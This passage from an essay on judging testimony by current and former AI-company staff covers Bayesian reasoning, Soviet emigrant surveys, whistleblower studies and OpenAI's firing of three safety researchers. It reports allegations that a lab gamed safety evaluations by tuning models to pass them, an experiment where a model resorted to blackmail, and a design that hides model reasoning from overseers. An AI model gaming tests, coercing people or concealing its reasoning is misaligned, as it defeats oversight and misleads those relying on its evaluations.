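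Under a standard formula, the average of n people's estimates is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates, where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. With 546 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Adding more people would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten. Nobody has measured the correlation at Anthropic, so ten is only an illustration. Leavers heard the same talks as stayers before they left, so the two groups can agree because they learned the same thing from the same person.

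### Stayers who talk anonymously

Staff who stay and have something specific to say about their employer mostly say it anonymously. In early 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone talked to more than 200 experts, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024). One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" at their lab and attributed it to the lab's wish not to slow its work. Another worried that their lab couldn't contain a human-level AI that tried to escape, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. A person with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass them.

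That last allegation is much closer to a broken commitment than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*. But Gladstone named neither the person nor the lab, so the lab couldn't answer and nobody else could check the allegation. The report also gives a poor idea of how common such views were. Not all of the 200 experts were lab employees, and people with worries had more reason to confide in Gladstone than people without them. The report's claim that "many" technical staff considered their labs' security inadequate could mean 12 people or half the workforce.

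The report is more useful on why stayers keep quiet. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of those who raised concerns expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly. If so, at least some stayers had the same complaints as the leavers in 2024 and had decided they could do more good from inside.

Anonymous disclosures since then have become more specific. The 16 cases that AIWI collected from the press include claims that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. Anyone with access to the schedules and staff lists could confirm or refute these claims. The OpenAI claim also makes it easier to believe what Robinson said publicly about sprinting from launch to launch there, but only if it came from other people.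 Someone who talks to a reporter anonymously in 2025 may resign and write an essay in 2026, and a reader would then count one witness twice.

Anonymity can also let staff who stay speak frankly about their work. In March 2026 Willison quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who had spoken to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus about an experiment in which the company's model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. The team member said the experiment was meant to produce results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. Someone on the team is well placed to know why it ran the experiment, and a company would be unlikely to put the reason so bluntly in an announcement. A colleague on the same project might still have described its purpose differently.

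Reporting on the mood inside a company is weaker evidence, because it often relies on former staff. Nolan's November 2026 account of Anthropic's culture, for example, quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, as saying that "many researchers I know" consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Those researchers might work at Anthropic, at its rivals or at neither. The Anthropic staff who publicly agreed with Coxon after his resignation are better evidence of the mood there, because they worked at the company and gave their names.

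### A survey of AI company staff

AIWI has tried a more systematic approach, an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which reporting channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and can book a separate interview.

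An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying its respondents. AIWI describes four checks. It recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is responding, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. A former employee could probably answer the trivial questions, and a friend of a current employee might too. Some wary employees may also notice that the check for odd patterns seems to conflict with the survey's promise of "no metadata collection", since AIWI also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

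Even a few impostors can distort a survey result when most real employees answer no. Suppose 100 real employees respond, and 10 say they know of a serious concern that their company ignored. If 10 impostors also respond and all say the same, the figure rises from 10% to 18%.

Even with perfect checks, the survey could be skewed by who chooses to respond. AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection, so its survey will probably attract people who already think this is important. The Information reported that some AI companies were supportive when AIWI started, but that the initial reaction "wasn't entirely friendly". That reaction may put off cautious staff. AIWI also can't calculate a response rate unless it knows how many people received an invitation.

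AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Even good results would answer only part of the question, because AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies and the topics it lists concern how staff raise worries and what happens to them. If half of respondents said they feared retaliation, that would help to explain why staff who stay are silent, but it wouldn't establish whether a particular developer had run its tests.

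### How scholars used emigrants to study the Soviet Union

Foreign scholars of the Soviet Union faced a similar problem on a far larger scale. They couldn't survey Soviet citizens at home, so they questioned people who had left. In 1950 and 1951 the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, funded by the US Air Force, interviewed 331 former Soviet citizens, mostly in West Germany and Austria. *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project* (Brandenberger, 2020) describes how much they differed from the Soviet population as a whole. Only 6% admitted to having been members or candidate members of the Communist Party, and about 80% had been arrested or had a family member who had. Men outnumbered women by nearly three to one. Slavs made up 95% of the interviewees but about 76% of the Soviet population.

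Three decades later, the Soviet Interview Project questioned emigrants who had recently settled in the United States. Its director, Millar, described the methods in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (1984). With help from resettlement agencies, the researchers listed 37,156 emigrants, of whom 33,618 met their criteria for age and date of arrival. They drew a random sample and completed 2,793 interviews, a response rate of 79%. This made the interviewees a good sample of recent emigrants but not of Soviet citizens, and Millar warned that formal statistical inference from one group to the other was unwarranted.

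Both projects asked a lot about ordinary life, such as jobs, schools and housing. Someone who hates a government has little reason to misreport how they found their flat, and many other people can describe the same thing. The later project also tried to keep the decision to leave from affecting the answers. Interviewers asked for the month each person had applied to emigrate, whether plans to leave had changed their life before that and, if so, when. They took the earlier date and asked about the five years before it, which they called the "last normal period". They marked this period on a chart in front of the respondent and referred back to it during the interview.

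This solved one problem but made the answers depend more on memory. Anderson (1986) calculated that the last normal period ended in December 1978 on average, more than four years before the average interview in May 1983. To limit this dependence, the project sampled only recent emigrants.

Another check was to compare emigrants who had left in different ways or for different reasons. The Harvard Project could make this comparison because some of its interviewees were former prisoners of war or forced labourers whom the war had brought west, while others had fled the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe. If both groups describe a factory in the same way, anger at the regime is unlikely to explain the description. The Soviet Interview Project also asked people about their present situation, partly to test whether life in America had changed how they saw the past.

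Despite all the arrests, many of the refugees in the Harvard interviews still held socialist views on economic and social questions, and Brandenberger writes that only a small minority were wholly anti-Soviet. Simple bias would not predict this, since the refugees had every reason to condemn the system. Their willingness to approve of parts of it makes their criticism of the rest more credible.

Researchers could also compare emigrants with people who intended to go home. The research group SAAOR studied Soviet audiences for Western radio by surveying Soviet citizens travelling abroad. It interviewed Jewish emigrants separately, and *Data Validation* (Parta, 2007) explains that SAAOR later compared the two sets of results with each other and with studies from inside the Soviet Union. SAAOR regarded emigrants as a special group and did not normally use them to estimate how many Soviet citizens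 listened. Travellers weren't a random sample either, since the state decided who could go abroad, but they had not chosen to leave for good.

Millar thought the Harvard findings had stood up well when the Soviet government released much more data and opened the country to foreign visitors in the 1950s. Berliner, an economist, said that the proportion of emigrants who accepted the regime's norms could not be used to estimate the proportion of Soviet citizens who did, but that scholars had come to accept the project's conclusions about how Soviet society worked, including whether it still had social classes. These favourable judgements deserve somewhat less weight because Millar ran the later project and Berliner had worked on the earlier one, so both had reason to think well of emigrant interviews.

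### Using the same checks on former AI staff

Several of these methods would work on former AI staff, but nobody appears to have tried them together. A researcher could list everyone who left a company's testing and launch teams over a set period, such as two years. Firms that track technical staff already compile similar lists from public profiles. Inviting everyone on the list, including people who left for a better offer and never posted about leaving, would avoid most of the selection bias that comes from who speaks out and whom the press covers.

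The response rate would matter a great deal. Suppose 60% of the leavers who replied said that a launch had gone ahead before the promised tests were finished. If 79% of the people on the list had replied, the true share among all the leavers would be between 47% and 68%, depending on how the rest would have answered. If only 10% had replied, it could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

The questions should be about events from before the person began to think of leaving. "Which tests had finished when the model launched?" is a better question than "Is the company reckless?", because two people with opposite opinions of the company could give the same answer. The researcher should include some questions with known answers, such as launch dates or the size of a team, and if former staff get those wrong, put less trust in their other answers.

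The researcher could then compare people who left over safety with people who left for more money at a rival. Suppose 80% of the first group and 20% of the second remember an unfinished test. Resentment might explain the gap, but people in the first group might also have left because they saw the company launch without finishing its tests. To separate these explanations, the researcher should compare people who worked on the same launch. If those who left for money remember the unfinished test as often as those who left over safety, motive is a poor explanation for the gap. If they remember it much less often, the researcher should look for documents before deciding whom to believe.

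Results would apply only to staff who resembled the leavers. Researchers on a related project about the Soviet armed forces called this group the "referent Soviet population", which *Soviet Military-Civilian Interview Project, 1983-1987* defines as the sector of society that the respondents could represent. For an AI company, it might be the engineers who worked on launches in 2025. Former engineers could describe how those launches usually went but would be a poor guide to what the sales staff thought or what the board discussed.

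The comparison with the Soviet Union breaks down because far fewer people witness a decision inside an AI company. Millions of people had stood in the same Soviet queues, so thousands of emigrants could describe them, whereas perhaps six people know why a company launched a model without waiting for a test result. Six accounts are too few for a meaningful average, and it is very hard to hide who talked. The Soviet Interview Project protected its respondents by sending their names to Canada, separately from their answers, but that wouldn't help an engineer whose former manager could recognise them from the description of a single meeting.

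## Accounts from people with a grievance

A grievance is a personal complaint against an employer, for example about a dismissal, a lost dispute or a closed team. Companies often respond to a critical account by pointing out that its author has one. This is a fair point, since people who have just lost their jobs may want their employer to look bad. How much it should count against the account depends on whether the grievance made the person more willing to speak, changed how they interpret their managers' behaviour, or led them to make something up.

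### What a grievance changes

In the earlier example of a skipped test, a former employee had a 30% chance of alleging it if it was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Suppose the company had dismissed this person, and that if they had left on good terms, the chances would have been only 6% and 1% because they would have had more to lose. The dismissal makes them five times as likely to make the allegation, whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore six in both cases, and the allegation should still raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the test was skipped from 20% to 60%.

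Silence from a dismissed employee is also slightly better evidence than silence from someone on good terms. It should lower the reader's estimate to 16%, as before, rather than only to 19%. The difference is small, but it applies to every damaging thing that an angry former employee could have alleged and didn't.

How willing people are to speak affects how serious their allegations are likely to be. Someone who likes their employer will probably go public only over something serious, while someone who is furious may also report problems that are real but perhaps minor, such as a late document or a badly run meeting.

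Anger is more of a problem when people explain why something happened than when they report what happened. If a model launches two days before a test finishes, an angry former employee may conclude that the managers didn't care about safety, while a colleague may think the managers misread the schedule. Since both agree on the dates, readers can accept those and give less weight to the angry employee's explanation.

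Readers should discount a claim most for the possibility that it was invented, because invention raises only the chance of hearing a false claim. If the dismissal had raised that chance to 15% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio would fall to two, and the reader should put the probability that the claim is true at 33%. The discount should be largest for things nobody else can check, such as a remark in a private conversation. Inventing a dated document is riskier, since the company could show that it doesn't exist.

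A bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Mark Felt, the senior FBI official who secretly helped The Washington Post with its Watergate reporting, had reason to resent President Nixon, who had passed him over for the job of FBI director. Historians still argue about how much that resentment drove him, but the White House was covering up its links to the burglary. Motive matters only while the audience depends on the speaker's word, and it stops mattering once a reporter has direct evidence, such as a test log.

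### Which came first

An employee can have a grievance because they complained and the company retaliated. People who learn that a critic had a dispute with the company tend to assume that the dispute produced the criticism. By the time the public hears from the critic, a case of retaliation looks the same as one in which the dispute came first.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of leaving OpenAI, he raised concerns before he had a grievance. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). By his account, relayed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier written a memo about the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says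 human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

If that is right, he criticised OpenAI's security before he was fired, so the firing can't explain the criticism. The memo and the warning should both have dates, so anyone who can see them can easily check this part of his account. The dates wouldn't establish whether the memo was correct, or whether the document he shared was as harmless as he says.

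Even a complaint that predates the dispute may be influenced by it, because someone who expects to lose their job may file a safety complaint first, hoping for legal protection or at least a more sympathetic account of their departure. It therefore helps to know when the person first had reason to expect trouble, which may be months before the dismissal. The accusation may also have become more serious since it was first made. If an employee wrote in March that a test was running late and said in October that the company had abandoned testing, the March email supports only the claim that the test was late.

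Sometimes the grievance and the allegation are about the same event. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which a technology company sets up a safety or ethics team, executives lose interest, and the team gradually loses its funding. Some members speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. If the company had promised to support the team, the cuts that upset its members are also the evidence that it broke its promise. Discounting their account because the cuts upset them would make this kind of broken promise almost impossible to report.

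### What studies of whistleblowers found

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at the motives of 30 whistleblowers. They picked the whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields, preferably from interviews with the whistleblower and reports in established newspapers.

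Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe their own motives as noble. To allow for this, Beri and Baker compared several people's versions of events and looked at what each whistleblower stood to gain compared with colleagues who kept quiet. They found a grudge in 10 cases, no grudge in 11, and too little evidence to tell in 9, so between 33% and 63% of the whistleblowers were acting partly on a grudge.

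They also found a moral motive in 26 cases and marked the other four as unclear, so at least six of the ten people with grudges must have had moral motives too. A whistleblower can therefore be both principled and bitter. But the method never led them to conclude that a moral motive was absent. Almost anyone who reports wrongdoing can give a moral reason for it, so the 87% figure may reflect how easy such reasons are to find more than what drove these people.

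The sample's bigger limitation is that Beri and Baker included only people who, by their description, tipped successfully. The study can therefore show that grudges are common among successful whistleblowers, but not whether they are even more common among false accusers, which a reader needs to know to judge a new allegation. If two-thirds of false accusers and one-third of accurate ones have a grudge, learning of a grudge should halve the odds that the allegation is true, and a reader who was at 60% should drop to 43%. If 63% of accurate accusers have a grudge instead, the reader should drop only to 59%.

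The study is more informative about the order of events. At least 77% of the insiders first reported the wrongdoing while they still worked for the organisation. Half of all the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside it, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, which in 20–30% of cases included an unjust dismissal. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. A journalist who met these people at the end of the process would have found that many had a serious grievance, in many cases because they had reported the wrongdoing.

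Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found even more retaliation in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

The 82% figure is based on the employees' own allegations and covers a few dozen people at most. It leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous, which is a sensible way to avoid retaliation. The three economists also started from frauds that had led to lawsuits, so they missed employees whose complaints went nowhere and employees who complained about a fraud that didn't exist. Even so, if most people who expose real fraud lose their jobs or their duties, a lost job is a poor reason to think that someone made the fraud up.

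Neither study systematically compared whistleblowers with colleagues who saw similar wrongdoing and said nothing. An Australian project called Whistling While They Work did. Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, surveyed 7,663 public servants at 118 agencies. About 71% had seen some form of wrongdoing in the previous two years, and most of them had not reported it. The researchers compared how those who reported it and those who stayed silent felt about their jobs and managers, and found little sign that those who reported were more disgruntled.

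The survey's timing makes this result stronger in one way. The survey took place after the whistleblowers had reported, and about 22% of them said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. One would expect such treatment to make whistleblowers as a group more bitter than silent witnesses, even if the two groups had started out the same.

But the survey covered only current employees, so it missed those who had resigned in anger or lost their jobs, the people whose accounts of AI companies the public hears. The researchers also excluded complaints that were only about the employee's own treatment at work. That was reasonable for a study of public-interest reporting, but it removed many of the most aggrieved people from the comparison. Roughly two-thirds of the people who received the questionnaire did not return it.

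The rates of mistreatment in these studies range from 22% among ordinary public servants to 82% among named employees in large fraud cases. Most of the Australians had reported internally, and few people outside their agencies heard about it. Someone who publicly criticises an AI company is closer to the employees in the fraud cases, at least in how much they embarrass the company. But nobody has measured the rate for AI companies, and a developer competing for scarce researchers may hesitate to be seen punishing one.

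### The argument over former members of religious groups

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about how far to trust people who leave a group on bad terms. David Bromley set out one influential view in *The Politics of Religious Apostasy*, a 1998 collection he edited. He reserved the word "apostate" for someone who leaves in open conflict and joins a coalition of the group's opponents. Apostates tend to tell a story of captivity, in which the group deceived and controlled them until they escaped. The story is useful to the coalition and also excuses the teller for having belonged to the group.

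Bromley thought such stories spread most easily about groups with few powerful allies, such as new religious movements. Businesses have allies as well as critics, and their dissidents more often become whistleblowers who take a specific complaint to a regulator. An established church can usually arrange for people to leave quietly. On this view, what the public hears about an organisation depends partly on its social standing, so two organisations that treated their members equally badly could have very different reputations.

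In a 1994 essay, the Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson argued that apostates need to justify their past and learn to rehearse tales of atrocities, and that neither researchers nor courts should readily treat them as reliable. The Church of Scientology, which has had many hostile former members, published the essay. This doesn't refute Wilson's argument, just as a grudge doesn't refute an apostate's account, but it shows that people who dismiss leavers' accounts can also have connections worth knowing about.

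Critics of this position could cite some terrible examples. Deborah Layton fled the Peoples Temple's settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, in May 1978, and swore in an affidavit the next month that its leader was rehearsing a mass suicide. More than 900 people died there and nearby that November. The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi later argued that in one catastrophe after another, hostile former members had been closer to the truth than sympathetic scholars. But he had chosen cases that ended in catastrophe, where the person who gave the direst warning was bound to look right. A fair test would also include groups whose former members predicted a disaster that never came.

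Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who studied communes, compared the accounts of people who had left with those of people who had stayed and found them about equally reliable. His finding is evidence against a general rule of trusting one group over the other. Members who stay also have reasons to justify themselves, as do employees who stay.

Most people who leave these groups aren't hostile. Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial movements. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, while fewer than one in ten said they felt angry, and a similar number felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. Wright excluded people who had been deprogrammed, meaning that their relatives had arranged for someone to seize them and argue them out of their beliefs. James Lewis (1986) included such people in a survey of 154 former members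 and found that they viewed their old groups much more negatively than those who had left voluntarily.

The angriest accounts therefore came disproportionately from people who had left in a particular way, and how they left seems to have shaped what they said about the years before. Dismissal by an AI company is nothing like deprogramming, which involved hours of pressure to see the group as evil. Bromley's point about excuses applies better to AI staff. Someone who spent three years making a model more capable and now thinks it is dangerous has a reason to say that the company misled them, because the alternative is that they knew and carried on. A reader can check that claim against what the company told them when they joined.

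### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang raises most of these problems. In September 2026 an article described Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the company's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

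The team suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in with METR. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the researchers' chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October.

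OpenAI first explained the firings before any of the three safety researchers had spoken publicly, saying they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers replied on 8 October with posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The next day OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

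The two sides agree on several points. Both accept that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of information as the reason. Neither seems to dispute that dealing with outside safety researchers was part of Korbak's job, since he was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. The three also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed, NPR reported.

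They disagree about what the three did and why OpenAI acted on it.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Korbak lose his job? | He broke policies on sensitive information | OpenAI told him orally that it was the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details | The investigation's findings, notes of the exit call, his messages to METR |
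| Did Balesni share confidential material? | He broke policies on sensitive information | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and never shared company intellectual property | The files he sent, the originals, any approvals |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She broke policies on sensitive information | She had needed access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards | The mailbox's access log, her requests to IT |
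| Did their safety work count against them? | No | Yes, and the stated reasons were a pretext | Managers' messages from before the investigation, records of how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

Several of the public statements are very weak evidence. OpenAI would deny firing people for raising safety concerns whether or not it had done so, and Balesni would deny leaking whether or not he had leaked. Chan quoted Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Balesni had lost his job a week earlier, so his judgement of OpenAI's motive should be discounted, as such judgements usually are.

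Wang's account is more useful because it is specific. Requests to an IT department normally leave a record, which OpenAI would hold, so inventing them would be risky. She also volunteered that the dispute was about an executive's inbox, which doesn't help her. But having access to an inbox is different from opening it, and the access log would show whether she opened it after she stopped needing to. OpenAI used the word "accessing" on 1 October, a week before Wang mentioned the inbox, so the company probably didn't come up with this complaint in response to her criticism. It could still have been looking for a reason to dismiss her.

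The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of a leak than they sound. People who leak secrets have a reason to use them, but so do people who care about privacy, and both are common among AI safety researchers. If 60% of leakers and 30% of innocent researchers used them, learning that someone did would double the odds that they leaked, raising a 10% probability to about 18%. The deletions also make the question harder to settle, because the messages could have shown either that the three leaked or that they didn't. If OpenAI's rules required staff to keep work messages, using the feature could be a violation even if the messages contained no secrets.

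According to Free Press Journal, The Wall Street Journal described the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible. This fits both stories, because people with that view would object to a design like Astra's. Their objection gave them a reason to leak the design and gave managers who favoured it a reason to want them gone.

OpenAI has an interest in saying it dismissed the researchers for their conduct, because retaliation against safety staff would bring political trouble and might discourage recruits. It also needs to protect its model designs, and may be unable to explain the dismissals fully without revealing them. The researchers want to clear their names, partly so that other employers will trust them with secrets, and to advance the cause they worked on. These motives don't show which side is right, but they do mean that each side would probably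 have told much the same story if the facts had been somewhat worse for it.

Both sides may also be partly right. The three could have broken a rule that many of their colleagues also break, and OpenAI could have enforced it against them because they were troublesome. NPR reported OpenAI's claim that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. The pretext theory would look weak if the company dismissed everyone else who did the same things, and much stronger if others got a warning. This comparison is probably the most useful evidence, and only OpenAI can supply it.

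OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish its investigation. It could still write to the three people it dismissed to explain why, since they already know whatever secrets they handled. Korbak said it had given him nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. A continued refusal would count only slightly against OpenAI, because lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible after a dismissal.

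Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly is a separate question from whether it keeps its safety commitments. They warned that it might retreat from its promise of outside evaluation, not that it had already broken it. That worry also predated their grievance. On 9 September, three weeks before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident.

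The most serious allegation since then concerns other events. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left out these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, Constantin reported.

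If the two employees gave their warnings in writing, the messages will be dated well before the dismissals, so the October dispute can't have prompted them. The messages would be strong evidence about OpenAI's testing, no matter who sent them. If either sender was among the three dismissed researchers, the messages would also make retaliation more plausible, although OpenAI waited months to act and had a suspected leak to investigate in between.

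The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

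## What the speaker stands to gain or lose

A former employee with no grievance may still have something to gain or lose if people believe their account. These interests are usually easier to check than grievances, because shareholdings, salaries, grants and lawsuits leave records.

### Listing the interests

A reader can begin by writing down everything the speaker owns, earns or hopes for that depends on what people think of the company.

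| Interest | Usual pull on the account | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Shares kept in the old company | Silence or praise | How many, on what terms, and when the speaker can sell |
| Shares given up | Little afterwards, except a wish to justify the sacrifice | Whether the company really took them |
| A job at a rival | Criticism of the old employer, silence about the new one | Date of the first talks |
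| A new company | Whatever helps to sell its product | Who the customers are |
| A nonprofit or grants | Emphasis on the danger that funders worry about | Who pays, and since when |
| A book | Drama, and keeping the best material for publication | Date of the contract |
| A lawsuit | Support for the legal claim, and no admissions | Sworn statements and documents |
| A political cause | Examples that favour the proposed law | What the speaker said before taking up the cause |
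| Standing among peers | Agreement with those peers | Whose opinion the speaker cares about |

These are only tendencies. For example, a shareholder who thinks a safety disaster would ruin the company has a financial reason to warn people of the risk.

One person's interests can also conflict, so it helps to go through the list separately for each claim. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company that would sell training data to the leading AI developers. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that early the next morning Ho called those developers overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell shares when they could. Ho himself had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell until some time after the company went public. He thought the price could plausibly halve, which would cost him about $350,000. Apart from publicity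 for his new business, he had little to gain from making these remarks.

Ho also argued that models were still bad at work that requires judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, and that the next gains would come from such tasks. His company planned to sell data for those tasks, so this claim deserves more suspicion than the one about share prices, though it may still be right. Ho told Roytburg that he left because of this view. If that is true, he started the business because of the belief, so the business can't explain why he held it.

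### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

Jan Leike published his "shiny products" criticism of OpenAI on 17 May 2024. On 28 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). Talks about the job may have begun before he published the criticism, so the public dates don't rule out that he already had the job in mind.

Leike could have criticized OpenAI to please a future employer. His views on safety could also have led to both the criticism and the move, by putting him at odds with OpenAI's leaders and making Anthropic a natural place to go. The move is weak evidence for one explanation over the other, because a safety researcher who objects to OpenAI but still wants to work on the most capable models has few other employers to choose from. For example, if 40% of sincere critics in Leike's position would join Anthropic,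 compared with 60% of critics who mainly wanted a better job, a reader who was 80% confident that he was sincere would become 73% confident after learning of the move.

Earlier statements would be better evidence. According to Goldman and Kahn, Leike said in his resignation post that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, but he wrote this after deciding to leave, so it isn't independent support. Any emails from 2023 asking for more computing power would be independent support if he sent them before he had any contact with Anthropic about a job.

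AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the later careers of the seven people who signed the 2024 open letter by name. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. But Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit, and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, runs the Alignment Research Center. Kokotajlo and Hilton made similar complaints without going to Anthropic, so a job there can't be the general explanation for criticism of OpenAI. The signatories may still have influenced one another, because many people in AI safety know each other.

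Leike's motive hardly matters for his most specific complaint, quoted in Lawfare, that his team had been "struggling for compute". The New Yorker later reported that the team got far less compute than OpenAI had pledged. If that report is accurate, it supports him wherever he went to work. Lawfare went further and suggested that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The shortage alone doesn't establish that, since a company with too few chips for all its projects might also break such a pledge. Lawfare's article also relied on Leike's own judgement, so the two aren't independent evidence.

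Anthropic stood to gain if people believed Leike, even if it had no influence on what he wrote. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping rivals attract researchers. But a rival can benefit from criticism just as easily when it is true.

Leike's new job at Anthropic matters more for judging what he has said since he took it. It gives him a reason to avoid criticising the company, so if he rarely criticises it in public, that is weak evidence that it has few faults.

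### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI for a rival, which they created. Besides the safety worries and personal conflicts with Altman, the founders doubted whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted with such a powerful technology, former employees told Nolan. According to The Decoder, the group objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019.

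Dario Amodei rejected that last explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had been involved in commercialising OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that he left because it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision of how to develop AI. By then he was running a company with its own commercial products, so he had a reason to deny leaving over commercialisation. But his work on GPT-3 is documented, and it makes it less likely that he simply objected to selling AI.

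Anthropic's founders have far more to gain from the story of their departure now than they did at the start. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, Nolan notes, and nobody in 2021 could be sure that its shares would ever be worth much. When it went public in November 2026, its market value reached about $1.76 trillion on the first day, before falling towards $1 trillion. A spokesperson described its aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". A company that competes on safety gains if customers and recruits believe that its founders left a less careful one. The founders' messages to colleagues in 2020 would therefore be better evidence than their statements now.

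Some of the evidence comes from before Anthropic existed. Amodei was head of safety at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, led safety and policy there from May to December 2020, according to The Decoder. They can't have invented their concern about safety to market a company they hadn't yet founded, but this doesn't show that they left because of it. The remark about personal conflicts does nothing for Anthropic's reputation, so a former employee who still owns Anthropic shares had no financial reason to make it up.

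The founders may also have had reasons to say less than they knew. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. Any OpenAI shares she holds would give her a reason to avoid damaging the company. The founders may have signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI, which AIWI says appears to have used such exit agreements since 2017. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from them except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, and it isn't publicly known whether any of Anthropic's founders had signed one.

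The departure is fairly good evidence that several senior people distrusted OpenAI's leadership in 2020. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken a particular safety commitment, because people can lose trust in their managers for many reasons.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Some critics give something up to speak. Economists call a statement a costly signal if making it requires the speaker to give up something that an insincere person would not.

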